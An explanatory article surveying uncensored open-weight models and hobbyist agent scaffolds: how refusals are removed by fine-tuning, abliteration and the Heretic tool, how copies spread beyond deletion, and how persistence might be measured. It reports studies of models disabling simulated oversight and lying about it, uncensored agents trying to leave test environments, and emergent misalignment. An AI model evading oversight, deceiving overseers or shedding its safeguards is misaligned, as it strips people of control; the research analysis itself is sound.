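# Deliberately unrestricted AI agents built from open-weight models and hobbyist scaffolds

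## What an unrestricted agent is and what would count as a persistent one

An unrestricted AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, and its builder has deliberately removed its refusals, the need for human approval of its actions, or the limits on its goal. Anyone can build one, because public sites offer both the models and the agent software for free. The best-known early example is ChaosGPT, which a hobbyist started in 2023 with the goal of destroying humanity. Such agents matter to AI safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that keep pursuing a goal despite resistance. It is an empirical question whether hobbyists have built such a system or only programs that produce a lot of text and little else.

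### The model

A language model is a program that computes a likely continuation of a text, one small piece at a time. The continuation depends on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. Even a small model has billions of them. Developers first train a model for weeks or months on a huge amount of text. The whole effort costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A later round of training, which takes much less computing power, shapes how the model responds. Further training on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning. A company might use it to adapt a general model to legal drafting or medical notes.

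Refusals also come from this later training. WYSU's public radio story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes large numbers of workers supplying examples of when and how to decline a request. Trained models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some innocent ones, and rephrasing a request as a poem may get it past a refusal. Companies can add separate filters that scan a model's inputs and outputs. But a refusal in the strict sense is a tendency in the model's weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change it.

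The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and users only send text and receive text back. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, close an account or fix a fault for everyone at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, alter them and run the model offline. The developer cannot take the release back. Deleting the copy on a hosting site stops many casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other sites, and nobody can force a correction onto them. The same access that lets a law firm fine-tune a model on contracts lets someone else train away its refusals, which produces an uncensored model.

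Without quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, many hobbyists would lack the hardware to run these models. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits per weight it loses some accuracy but takes up only 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of altered models and the programs that use them, treats this compression as the step that turns a published model into one people can readily use.

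### One action, from goal to command and back

On its own, a model only produces text. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", settled in 2025 on defining one as a language model "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the surrounding program, called the scaffold, will run when the model's output calls for it. Tools can search the web, write files, run commands or make payments.

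Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used a loop simple enough to follow completely. Their agents worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and one task was to build the highest possible tower out of two of them. An agent did not know the heights. It could only request measurements, each with a typical error of 10%. One action runs like this:

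1. The scaffold assembles a text that contains general instructions, the goal, the format for actions and a record of everything so far.
2. The model takes in that text and generates a continuation, usually some reasoning followed by an action in the required format, such as a request to measure block A.
3. The scaffold finds the request in the output and runs the matching function, which returns a reading of, say, 7.3 centimeters.
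4. The scaffold adds the reading to the record and calls the model again with the longer text.

The loop repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. If the builder replaces the measuring function with one that runs commands on a real computer, the same four steps produce an agent that can edit files or rent a server. The model still only writes text, and the scaffold runs the commands.

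An ordinary language model retains nothing between calls, so the text it receives each time has to include the agent's goal. A long record can push the goal out of that text. In an account that Willison quotes, Anthropic's engineers had their research agent save its plan to a separate memory because the model would lose access to anything beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The loop can also fail because the model makes up the environment's replies. Models trained to reason at length did this frequently when Everitt and colleagues tried them, which made systematic testing difficult.

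### Three things "unrestricted" can mean

"Unrestricted" can describe a change to the model, a change to the scaffold or a choice of goal, and each can occur without the others.

Removing a model's refusals changes only its weights and does not make it an agent. Among 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend uncensored models, 10a Labs classified 37% as general-purpose chatbots. Such a chatbot will write what other models decline to write, but nothing further happens until the person reading the answer acts. Its purpose may also be respectable. WYSU cites cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks as examples.

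The scaffold can pause before executing a command and ask a human to approve it. Willison observed that Operator, the browser agent OpenAI released in January 2025, did this often. In the demonstration, OpenAI's staff took over the browser to type in credit card details themselves. If a builder leaves out the pause, the agent executes each command as soon as the model generates it. The model may still refuse everything it was trained to refuse, and the agent's goal may be harmless. The block-stacking agents were of this kind. They ran on ordinary commercial models, and no one had to approve each measurement.

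The operator is the person who sets up the agent, gives it a goal and can stop it. Changing the goal takes no technical skill. People have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence, according to WYSU. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory experiments on agents in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models' refusals had not been removed, yet some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so.

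A goal can also be unlimited without sounding harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of making money, which is good as long as fraud is excluded. An instruction to make as much money as possible by any means removes that condition and can never be completed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, someone might deliberately direct an AI system against human control out of malice, because they believe less human control would be desirable, or because they have grown attached to an AI and object to restricting it on ethical grounds. It is not known how common these motives are.

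Builders often combine the changes, though they make them in different places. 10a Labs looked at 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators built on uncensored models and concluded that the malicious part came from prompts, connected tools and interface design. The developers had not modified the models further.

The combination matters because one restriction can make up for the lack of another. If the model can still refuse, it may decline at any call, and a long destructive project needs many calls. If the operator must still approve commands, they see each one before it runs. None of the three changes makes the model more capable, but an agent with neither safeguard and a destructive goal is limited only by the model's ability and by what the scaffold lets it do, such as use the internet, spend money or open accounts.

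### Why persistence is in dispute

Many arguments about AI takeover assume a system that pursues one goal coherently over a long time. Such a system would come into conflict with people over money, computing power and its own continued operation, because these help with almost any goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that this reasoning depends heavily on coherence, since a less coherent system can tend toward an outcome without seeking everything that would help bring it about. Critics think language models are less coherent in this way. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents generally behave less coherently, because acting only to achieve a well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on anything complex. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe large language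 models as "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers", which move through a space of possible states and head for a goal only so far as training makes them. Defenders of the takeover argument can accept most of this. *LLMs as a planning overhang* agrees that leading models do not seem to have goals they try to maximize, but argues that people will eventually make competent agents that do. Some will build agents "for the heck of it", in the words of AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*. On this view, the takeover argument needs only one of the many deployed systems to be persistent, so the behavior of the typical system hardly matters.

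People disagree about whether a scaffold can supply the steadiness that a model lacks, and about how much coherence a dangerous system needs. On the first question, Jakub Kraus, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, expected people to build more goal-directed systems out of language models and named AutoGPT, an early public program that ran a model in a loop. In a debate Kraus imagines, Sohl-Dickstein replies that this will probably take hard, incremental, deliberate work. On the second, Kraus asks the reader to imagine the US Congress, which ranked among the least coherent organizations in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, with the power to achieve nearly anything. He thinks it would still gather what it needed, so being somewhat coherent is enough. But the thought experiment assumes this power, which a hobbyist's agent would have to acquire. A commenter on *Ability to solve long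 horizon tasks correlates with wanting* says that models in an AutoGPT-type scaffold already want things, and that wanting comes in degrees.

### Four tests

Whether a program wants anything is hard to settle by looking at it. What it does over weeks, and after setbacks, is easier to observe. A persistent optimizer is an agent that passes four tests:

- It keeps the same goal across sessions and restarts.
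- It finds a new route after something blocks the old one.
- It makes more progress when it has more time and resources.
- It keeps itself running without its operator.

The same tests apply to every agent discussed below, including ChaosGPT, and an agent can pass some and fail others. For example, a computer worm keeps itself running without an operator, but it follows fixed instructions and stops spreading when someone patches the vulnerability it exploits. A coding agent may work around many obstacles but stop when it finishes its task.

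*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because a system can pursue an arbitrarily chosen goal only if something keeps track of that choice. In a language-model agent, that state is usually a piece of text that the scaffold loads at every start. Storing text is trivial, so the test of whether an agent has kept its goal is whether its actions still serve the goal in the file after a week of restarts and unrelated results. Movement away from that goal is called goal drift.

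When one approach fails, a persistent optimizer has to try a different one that leads to the same end. An agent whose password is rejected by a website passes this test if it finds the information elsewhere, but not if it submits the same password forty times. Everitt and colleagues built a small version of the test. They asked agents to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a height fixed in advance, and recorded whether the agent gave up or started again. Starting again shows some persistence, but the researchers also warn that a model can get stuck repeating one output, and counting attempts would not distinguish the two.

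*Gaining from time and resources.* An agent that posts twice as many messages in twice the time has not necessarily made progress toward its goal. In the block world, progress is easy to measure. A single reading is typically off by 10%, and the average of 25 independent readings by about 2%. No comparable scale exists for a goal like ending humanity. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, which needs well-defined targets such as multiple-choice answers or software tests. For open-ended goals, evidence of progress has to come from intermediate gains that almost any plan would require, such as money or access to computers.

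An agent that works through the night on its operator's computer runs without the operator only in the weakest sense, because the operator pays for the electricity and can switch it off. A clearly independent agent would recover from crashes, replace access it has lost and obtain its own computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a more demanding ability, which is for an agent to create and maintain copies of itself. It notes that the models of 2025 could not reliably pass the identity checks involved in renting cloud computers.

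A failure on any of these tests is open to two readings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not the absence of a goal. Everitt and colleagues separate the two with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of ability − random result)

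They calculate the "full use" figure by testing each skill alone. For the tower task, they measured a model's errors when its only job was to estimate one block's height, then simulated 10,000 rounds in which a builder with those errors picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random choice gives a tower of 15 centimeters, full use of the model's ability gives 17, and the agent builds one of 16. The ratio is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. An agent with weak skills still scores 1 if it uses them fully. Most of the eight commercial models in the experiment, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

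The ratio covers a single short task, and nobody can compute it for an agent with an open-ended goal on the open internet. But the reason a hobbyist agent failed still affects what we can infer about later ones. If the agent kept trying but lacked the skill, its operator may need only to load a better model into the same scaffold. If it drifted from its goal while it could still pursue it, more skill alone may not help.

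## What changing a model's weights does to its behavior

People remove refusals from open-weight models in three main ways. Fine-tuning on conversations that contain no refusals teaches a model to answer where it used to decline. Direct editing, often called abliteration, changes some of the weights without further training to weaken the internal signal that leads to a refusal. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, which may refuse less if one of the originals was uncensored. All three aim to change a single behavior, but they can also affect a model's accuracy, its skill with tools and its judgment. A different kind of fine-tuning, on narrow examples of bad behavior, can make a model more hostile in general.

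### Compliance with unsafe requests

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the first large survey of uncensored models, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for repositories with words such as "uncensored" in their names or descriptions, and collected the records of 8,608. Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models, chosen to cover the main model families, and five original models for comparison. Each model received 50 requests for things like phishing messages, election disinformation or ways around regulations. The original models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%.

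The averages cover a wide range. One of the five original models, a 14-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests. Compliance also includes vague answers that would not help anyone much. Most of the 20 modified models were not made from any of the five originals, so the gap is a better guide to what someone can expect after downloading an uncensored model than to the effect of the modification itself.

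Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost zero to more than 75%, while compliance with requests for biased content rose the least. Model size had no consistent effect. One model with about 14 billion weights ranked sixth for compliance, ahead of many larger ones, and a model compressed to 5 bits per weight ranked second. A hobbyist whose modest hardware requires a less capable model can therefore still run one that is as compliant as larger models.

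The journal version's 80.0% is a better figure for the modified models than the 74.1% that some later work quotes. The lower figure comes from Sokhansanj's preprint, posted about a month before the journal version, which also gives a slightly lower figure for the original models, 18.8%. The two versions used different language models to grade the answers. For the journal version, Sokhansanj labeled 300 answers by hand and compared five possible graders against those labels. The preprint's grader matched the hand labels on whether a model had complied in 89.0% of cases, and its replacement, GPT-5, matched them in 99.7%. The change of grader is the most likely reason the journal version's figure is higher, although Sokhansanj does not give a reason and the two versions also sort the requests into different categories.

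### The cost in ability

Sokhansanj concluded that refusals can be removed without sacrificing capability, because only 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and another 2.6% were nonsense. This is weak evidence, since a model can write fluent answers and still have become worse at arithmetic or at telling facts from rumors.

The LessWrong post *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with an abliterated version that people had downloaded more than 200,000 times. Both were tested on TruthfulQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The original model chose the correct answer 40.3% of the time and the abliterated one 34.5%. Under a second scoring method, the score fell from 58.4% to 51.3%. The gap was much smaller on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that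 covers subjects from history to medicine. The original scored 84.4% and the abliterated model 83.8%, a difference small enough to be noise.

The modified model's producer had called its own method crude, and the post's author bet that this accounted for about 75% of the drop in the model's TruthfulQA score. The author then made a more careful version. It refused none of 39 test requests, compared with seven for the downloaded model and 35 for the original, yet about 88% of the drop remained. The suggested explanation is that TruthfulQA asks about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and other subjects that models learn to treat with caution, so removing that caution would also remove some of the model's resistance to popular falsehoods. The result comes from one model, and the drop was at or above the top of the range reported for older models.

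Other models lose other abilities. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports that one method of abliteration lowered the score of one model, Yi-1.5-9B, by 18.8 percentage points to 52.1% on GSM8K, a test of school-level math problems. Another method left the same model at 72.4%. The typical measurement error was about 1.3 points. Two uncensored versions of one model can thus differ by 20 points on simple math, and a person choosing between them on a download page may have no way to tell. The problem may be worse for the largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes abliteration at the scale of leading models as uncertain and in many cases damaging to performance.

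### Tool use and tasks with many steps

An agent must also write every command in the exact format its scaffold expects and use the results, a skill these exams do not measure.

An early test found that removing a model's refusals did little to reduce its ability to carry out tasks with tools. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 28 harmful tasks, including phishing, blackmail and bribery. The unmodified model refused all 28 in an ordinary chat. When it was connected to tools such as a simulated mailbox and a simulated cryptocurrency wallet, it completed 18 and refused seven. After the researchers removed its refusals, only two tasks ended in a refusal or another failure. Its results on harmless tasks fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

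So refusal training had carried over poorly from chat to agentic tasks, and modifying the model increased the number of completed tasks by less than its perfect record in chat would suggest. The tasks were also short. In one, the agent had to offer a simulated senator cryptocurrency for a vote. The senator sent one prewritten reply asking for the money first, and the agent paid. For some tasks, the only check on success was the agent's own report.

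David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, ran a larger comparison with stricter checks. They ran four open-weight models and an uncensored version of each in the same scaffold, on 30 small programming problems with planted security flaws. An agent might have to name the function that contained a flaw, for instance, or confirm that a repaired program no longer had it. Each of the eight models attempted every problem five times, for 150 runs per model, and made 60 attempts at ordinary coding tasks as a control.

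| Model | Security tasks solved: original | Security tasks solved: uncensored | Ordinary coding tasks solved: original | Ordinary coding tasks solved: uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The logs of the larger Gemma contain no refusals by either version, so refusals do not seem to explain why its uncensored version did better at security work. The uncensored versions also did better on ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse. An original model that fails all 60 attempts at small coding tasks probably has trouble with the scaffold rather than with coding. In a trial with a scaffold that accepted only perfectly formatted commands, the original 31B model failed to use its tools properly in all 50 runs,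 and the uncensored version failed to in one. A less strict scaffold fixed those failures, but the original still solved nothing in the matching 50 runs, while the uncensored version had 10 successes. David and Gervais caution that people who modify a model may also change its compression or the layout of its instructions, so an uncensored copy can differ from the original in more than its refusals.

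The result for Llama was the opposite. Its uncensored version failed at using the tools in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original. An agent built on it would never refuse, but it would usually get nothing done. No model solved the hardest problems, which required triggering a flaw or verifying a repair by running a test.

The uncensored models occasionally broke the rules of the experiment. In 5.3% of its runs, the uncensored 26B Gemma did something David and Gervais classed as unsafe, a category that includes trying to leave the closed test environment or reach outside systems. These were isolated events within assigned tasks, and David and Gervais do not present them as attempts to pursue a separate goal.

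### Changes in judgment

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether abliteration also changes a model's choices on questions it was already willing to answer. Two open-weight models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, and an abliterated version of each read the same analysts' notes on 60 companies listed in Warsaw. They then bet on whether each share price would rise or fall, a task that no model refused. Each model made 5,400 bets (60 companies × 18 weeks × 5 repetitions). Weekly price movements are close to a coin flip, so nobody expected the models to predict them well. A steady difference between a model and its altered copy would show that abliteration had changed the model's inclinations.

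Both abliterated models were more optimistic than their originals. Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and Qwen 7.4 points more often. The gap appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. Both models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they had to criticize their own decision. But stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The same producer had modified both models, so this difference probably lies in the models themselves. Abliteration did not make either model better at forecasting.

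Fafuła measured something close to persistence by giving each model the same information five times and checking whether it placed the same bet. All four models, original and abliterated, did so in 91% to 95% of cases. Abliteration changed which bets the models tended to place, but not how consistently they placed them. This is only weak evidence about agents, because repeating an answer to identical information is much easier than sticking to a goal for a week while circumstances change.

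The abliterated Gemma in the study came with an outdated template, the file that determines how a scaffold lays out instructions for the model. The template garbled the instructions in the first round of tests, so Fafuła threw out those results and ran the tests again. Such problems affect much research on hobbyist models, and a similar hidden difference could also explain the large Gemma gains in the security experiment.

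Fafuła's result comes from one producer's models, one role and prompts in Polish. Fafuła notes that the optimism may be part of a more general positive or agreeable tendency. That tendency might help explain the drop on TruthfulQA, since the popular answer to a question is often the agreeable one. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different models and neither tested this explanation.

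### Training that adds a character

Fine-tuning can also add a tendency that may extend far beyond the training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to around 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It suggested that AI should enslave humans when asked for its philosophical thoughts, and it sometimes gave bad or violent advice on other questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

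GPT-4o is a closed model, but the effect also occurs in open-weight ones. Turner and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London fine-tuned small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that these models became misaligned more often than those trained on insecure code. The rate depended on the model. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports a rate below 10% for Llama and Gemma models trained on the extreme-sports data.

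The meaning of these percentages depends on how researchers score answers. Usually, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Position* applied this method to models fine-tuned on harmless data. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, and after training on crude toilet-humor preferences, 4.5% did. An earlier experiment with insecure code had found 4.0%. A rate of about 5% therefore does not prove that training on malicious examples has given a model a malicious character. The 20% that Betley and colleagues found is well above this level.

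The new character also varies between models, and even between two training runs of the same model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 12 open-weight models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. Eleven of them went through this process twice, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed emergent misalignment both times. Three more showed it in one of their two runs. None of the models with 20 billion weights or fewer showed it.

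Hobbyists mostly use those small models. The most common size among the uncensored models in Sokhansanj's survey was about 8 billion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, Qwen3-235B takes up almost 120 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory can hold. Turner and colleagues found the effect in small models, so small size alone does not prevent it. But fine-tuning a small model on bad code probably won't make it broadly malicious.

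Where the character does appear, it may be easy to reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that further training could switch models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior, even when the good and bad examples were equal in length. When the lengths differed, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but much of that effect was due to the difference in length. The character stays as it was at the end of training if the weights are kept fixed, but the finding makes it less plausible that the training had created a deep and stable aim.

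Researchers have competing ideas about what the training changes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that it erodes the alignment a model acquired earlier. If so, a misaligned model would have lost some of its restraints but not necessarily gained a purpose. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of misbehavior separately. Models with similar overall rates of misbehavior could misbehave in very different ways, which also counts against a single new purpose. Domingues and colleagues also warn that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

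People can also deliberately train a persona into a model and pass it on to another. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to adopt an "awakened" persona from online communities, then used that model's description of what a successor should preserve to train a fresh copy of GPT-4o. The copy favored the same identity even without instructions to adopt it. When the copy was given those instructions, the first model could not reliably distinguish the copy's answers from its own. The persona carried over more weakly to a Llama model, and both transfers required people to set up the process and another AI system to help.

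### From "will not refuse" to "pursues a goal"

Removing refusals only changes how a model responds to requests, and the goal still has to come from the scaffold. An uncensored model will write a plan to destroy humanity if someone asks for one, but this doesn't show that it has a goal of carrying the plan out. The modified Llama agents that offered bribes did so because bribery was part of their assigned task, and they stopped when the task was over.

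Experiments on commercial and open-weight models with their safety training intact also suggest that misconduct depends heavily on the situation. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents for harmful actions that nobody had asked them to take. The average rate was 36.3% for Grok 4.20 and 33.1% for DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero. But rates were close to zero when the scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity, and *AM-Bench* concludes that such behavior "does not occur spontaneously". This may not hold for uncensored models, which might need less provocation. Their builders can also write both a threat and an opportunity into an agent's instructions.

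There is a better case for thinking that refusal removal makes an agent persist, even if it supplies no goal. Suppose a model declines each call with probability *p*, and one refusal ends the project. The chance of getting through *n* calls is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a 1% chance of refusing each call, an agent has only about a 5% chance of completing a 300-call project without a refusal. If changing the weights lowers the refusal rate to 0.01%, that chance rises to about 97%. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real refusals do not occur at random. A scaffold may also call the model again after a refusal, which makes each refusal less of an obstacle. Still, the calculation shows how an agent could seem much more determined when the only change is that its model refuses less often.

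Removing refusals helps only if they were the main thing stopping the agent. In the security experiment, the failures came instead from badly formatted commands, wrong function names and missing tests, and modifying Llama made badly formatted commands much more common. If each call also has a 1% chance of a fatal tool error, an agent that never refuses still has only about a 5% chance of finishing 300 calls. The experiments on uncensored agents also offer little evidence on the four tests of persistence. David and Gervais gave every run a fixed time limit and a maximum number of calls, Lermen and colleagues ended each run when the agent gave its final answer, and Fafuła asked for a single decision at a time.

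Emergent misalignment comes closer to providing a goal, because some of the model's answers contain one, such as enslaving humans. But in the original experiment, even GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about a fifth of the time, and an agent would not get very far with an aim that appeared so inconsistently. A scaffold could change this, because a single hostile plan in the agent's record might influence everything that follows. The experiments on emergent misalignment described here scored answers to separate questions, so they cannot show whether this would happen or how soon the agent would drift from the plan.

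## How modified models spread and what people run them for

Several people or companies usually work on an uncensored model before anyone builds something with it. One model that 10a Labs traced began as Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion weights. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid the creator of a popular uncensored family called Dolphin to make a version that rarely refuses. Other people then published 73 compressed copies. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 12 gigabytes, which many home computers can hold. By early 2026, 77 public software projects used either this model or Venice.ai's paid service.

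### Producers and repackagers

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidate repositories. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them, rejecting 30% as false matches and classifying 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. Most of the rest were merges.

The copies are spread very unevenly. One producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of them, an average of more than nine each. The other originals average fewer than two, and many may have none.

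At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Other people do most of the repackaging, since only 24% of producers also do it. Repackaging is also far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all the copies and the largest alone making 36%. The largest account takes requests from the public and has partly automated the conversion. Another of the three mostly converts ordinary models, and uncensored models are a small part of its output. Much of the distribution therefore seems to be routine work by people who convert whatever others ask for.

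Production has also become easier. In late 2025 the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates the removal of refusals. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Heretic accounted for 54% of the originals in early 2026. Other or unidentified methods accounted for roughly 150 a month, still well above the old rate, so Heretic may not explain the whole increase. But producers did not name the tool they used for more than a third of all originals, and some of those could also have been made with Heretic.

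### Why deleting an upload does not remove a model

Hugging Face deletes some uncensored models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in October the site took down a modified version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Other "unrestricted" models from the same uploader stayed up. The site's policy bans models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but it does not clearly cover models that merely lack refusals. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored" or something similar.

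Deleting a model's repository does not remove its compressed copies, which usually belong to other accounts and are sometimes on other sites. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one of the five other hosting platforms they checked.

Some people also store copies where no hosting company can delete them. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes an archive of the same name, whose members send model files directly to one another over BitTorrent. At the end of November 2026, 23 of the 33 entries in its catalog were abliterated models. A member who shares the only remaining copy of a model earns credit at four times the normal rate. All the original repositories were still available on Hugging Face on December 1, so for now the archive is a precaution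 against deletion.

Deleting a model can still work if nobody has copied it. Deletion might also work better against repackagers than against producers, because a few accounts do most of the repackaging. One of the three largest repackagers has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed models. 10a Labs says copies of them remain elsewhere, but does not say how many. Even if every copy of a modified model disappeared, anyone with the original could make a similar one. The tool Heretic can do this in a few minutes, according to WYSU, and Weidmann is working to keep it available in case hosting sites remove uncensored models.

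### A few families of models

Nearly all this activity depends on a few companies that release open-weight models. In the 10a Labs census, roughly 30% of the repositories were based on Meta's Llama and another 30% or so on Alibaba's Qwen. Google's Gemma and models from the French company Mistral bring the total to nearly 80%. Chinese models were the basis for only 1% of new repositories in early 2024, but for around half since the spring of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. Producers seem to choose Qwen for its wide use rather than its Chinese origin.

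Software projects are concentrated too. Of the 1,643 projects that 10a Labs found on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, 30% use Dolphin models. This is mainly because Dolphin is in the catalog of Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's computer. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, while only 14% send users directly to Hugging Face.

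Easy installation may matter more than the number of models available. Developers started about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before Heretic's release and at about the time that Ollama's catalog matured. The timing doesn't prove a causal link, but it suggests that the many new models released since late 2025 may not have led to a similar increase in new uses. Projects built on the same few models are also likely to share weaknesses, so there are fewer independent attempts than projects.

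### What people build

The largest groups among the 1,643 projects are general-purpose chatbots (37%), cybersecurity tools (16%) and document-processing programs (16%). Another 92 projects offer erotic role-play or stories. Few of the projects are well known. Together they have about 11,600 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like), an average of seven per project.

10a Labs reports that 411 projects, or 25%, are explicitly malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of material that is merely offensive. The rest count as ambiguous because they could serve harmful or legitimate purposes.

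An AI classifier made these judgments in a single pass. Nobody compared a sample with human judgments, so the error rate is unknown. If the classifier misjudged 10% of the malicious projects and 10% of the others, a true share of about 19% would show up as 25%. A project's description can also overstate what its code does, particularly when the author wants to seem dangerous.

Human reviewers found a much lower figure in an earlier, smaller search. Two security professionals spent a week reading 1,045 GitHub repositories for Lin and colleagues and agreed that 229 used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and most of the other projects had benign purposes. The two searches are hard to compare because Lin and colleagues searched only for model names, while 10a Labs also searched for types of application, and the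 number of projects grew quickly in between. But the gap is a good reason not to treat 25% as settled.

Commercial websites focus more on sexual content. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 sites ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered erotic stories. Some sites offered more than one of these. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to run such models at home.

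Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including ordinary base models that never had refusals to remove, so the study's headline numbers cover more than deliberately modified models. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model with nearly 20 million downloads. The top ten, most of them also general-purpose models, account for almost half of all downloads on the list. About three-quarters of the 11,598 entries are compressed versions of other models, and only 8% of entries have more than 10,000 downloads.

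### Chat programs and agents

Nobody has counted how many of these projects are agents that act over many steps. 10a Labs sorted projects by purpose, which doesn't show whether they are agents. A cybersecurity tool could be an agent that runs commands for hours or a chat window that answers questions about hacking. A document processor may carry out many steps in an order its programmer fixed, without the model choosing any of them.

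The chatbots and the erotic role-play and storytelling projects make up about 43% of the total. Most of these probably only reply when a person writes to them. Many of the 110 projects that mention the messaging service Telegram probably work the same way, putting an uncensored model behind an ordinary chat account. The remaining 57% is therefore a generous upper limit on the share of agents, and the true share could be far lower. Even an agent may stop after a short task. Someone would have to read its code or watch it run to tell whether it could pursue a goal for a week.

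### Exposed servers

Another way to look for agents is to scan the internet for computers that run open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the internet, on purpose or by mistake. Ollama does not require a password by default, so anyone who finds an exposed computer can use its models.

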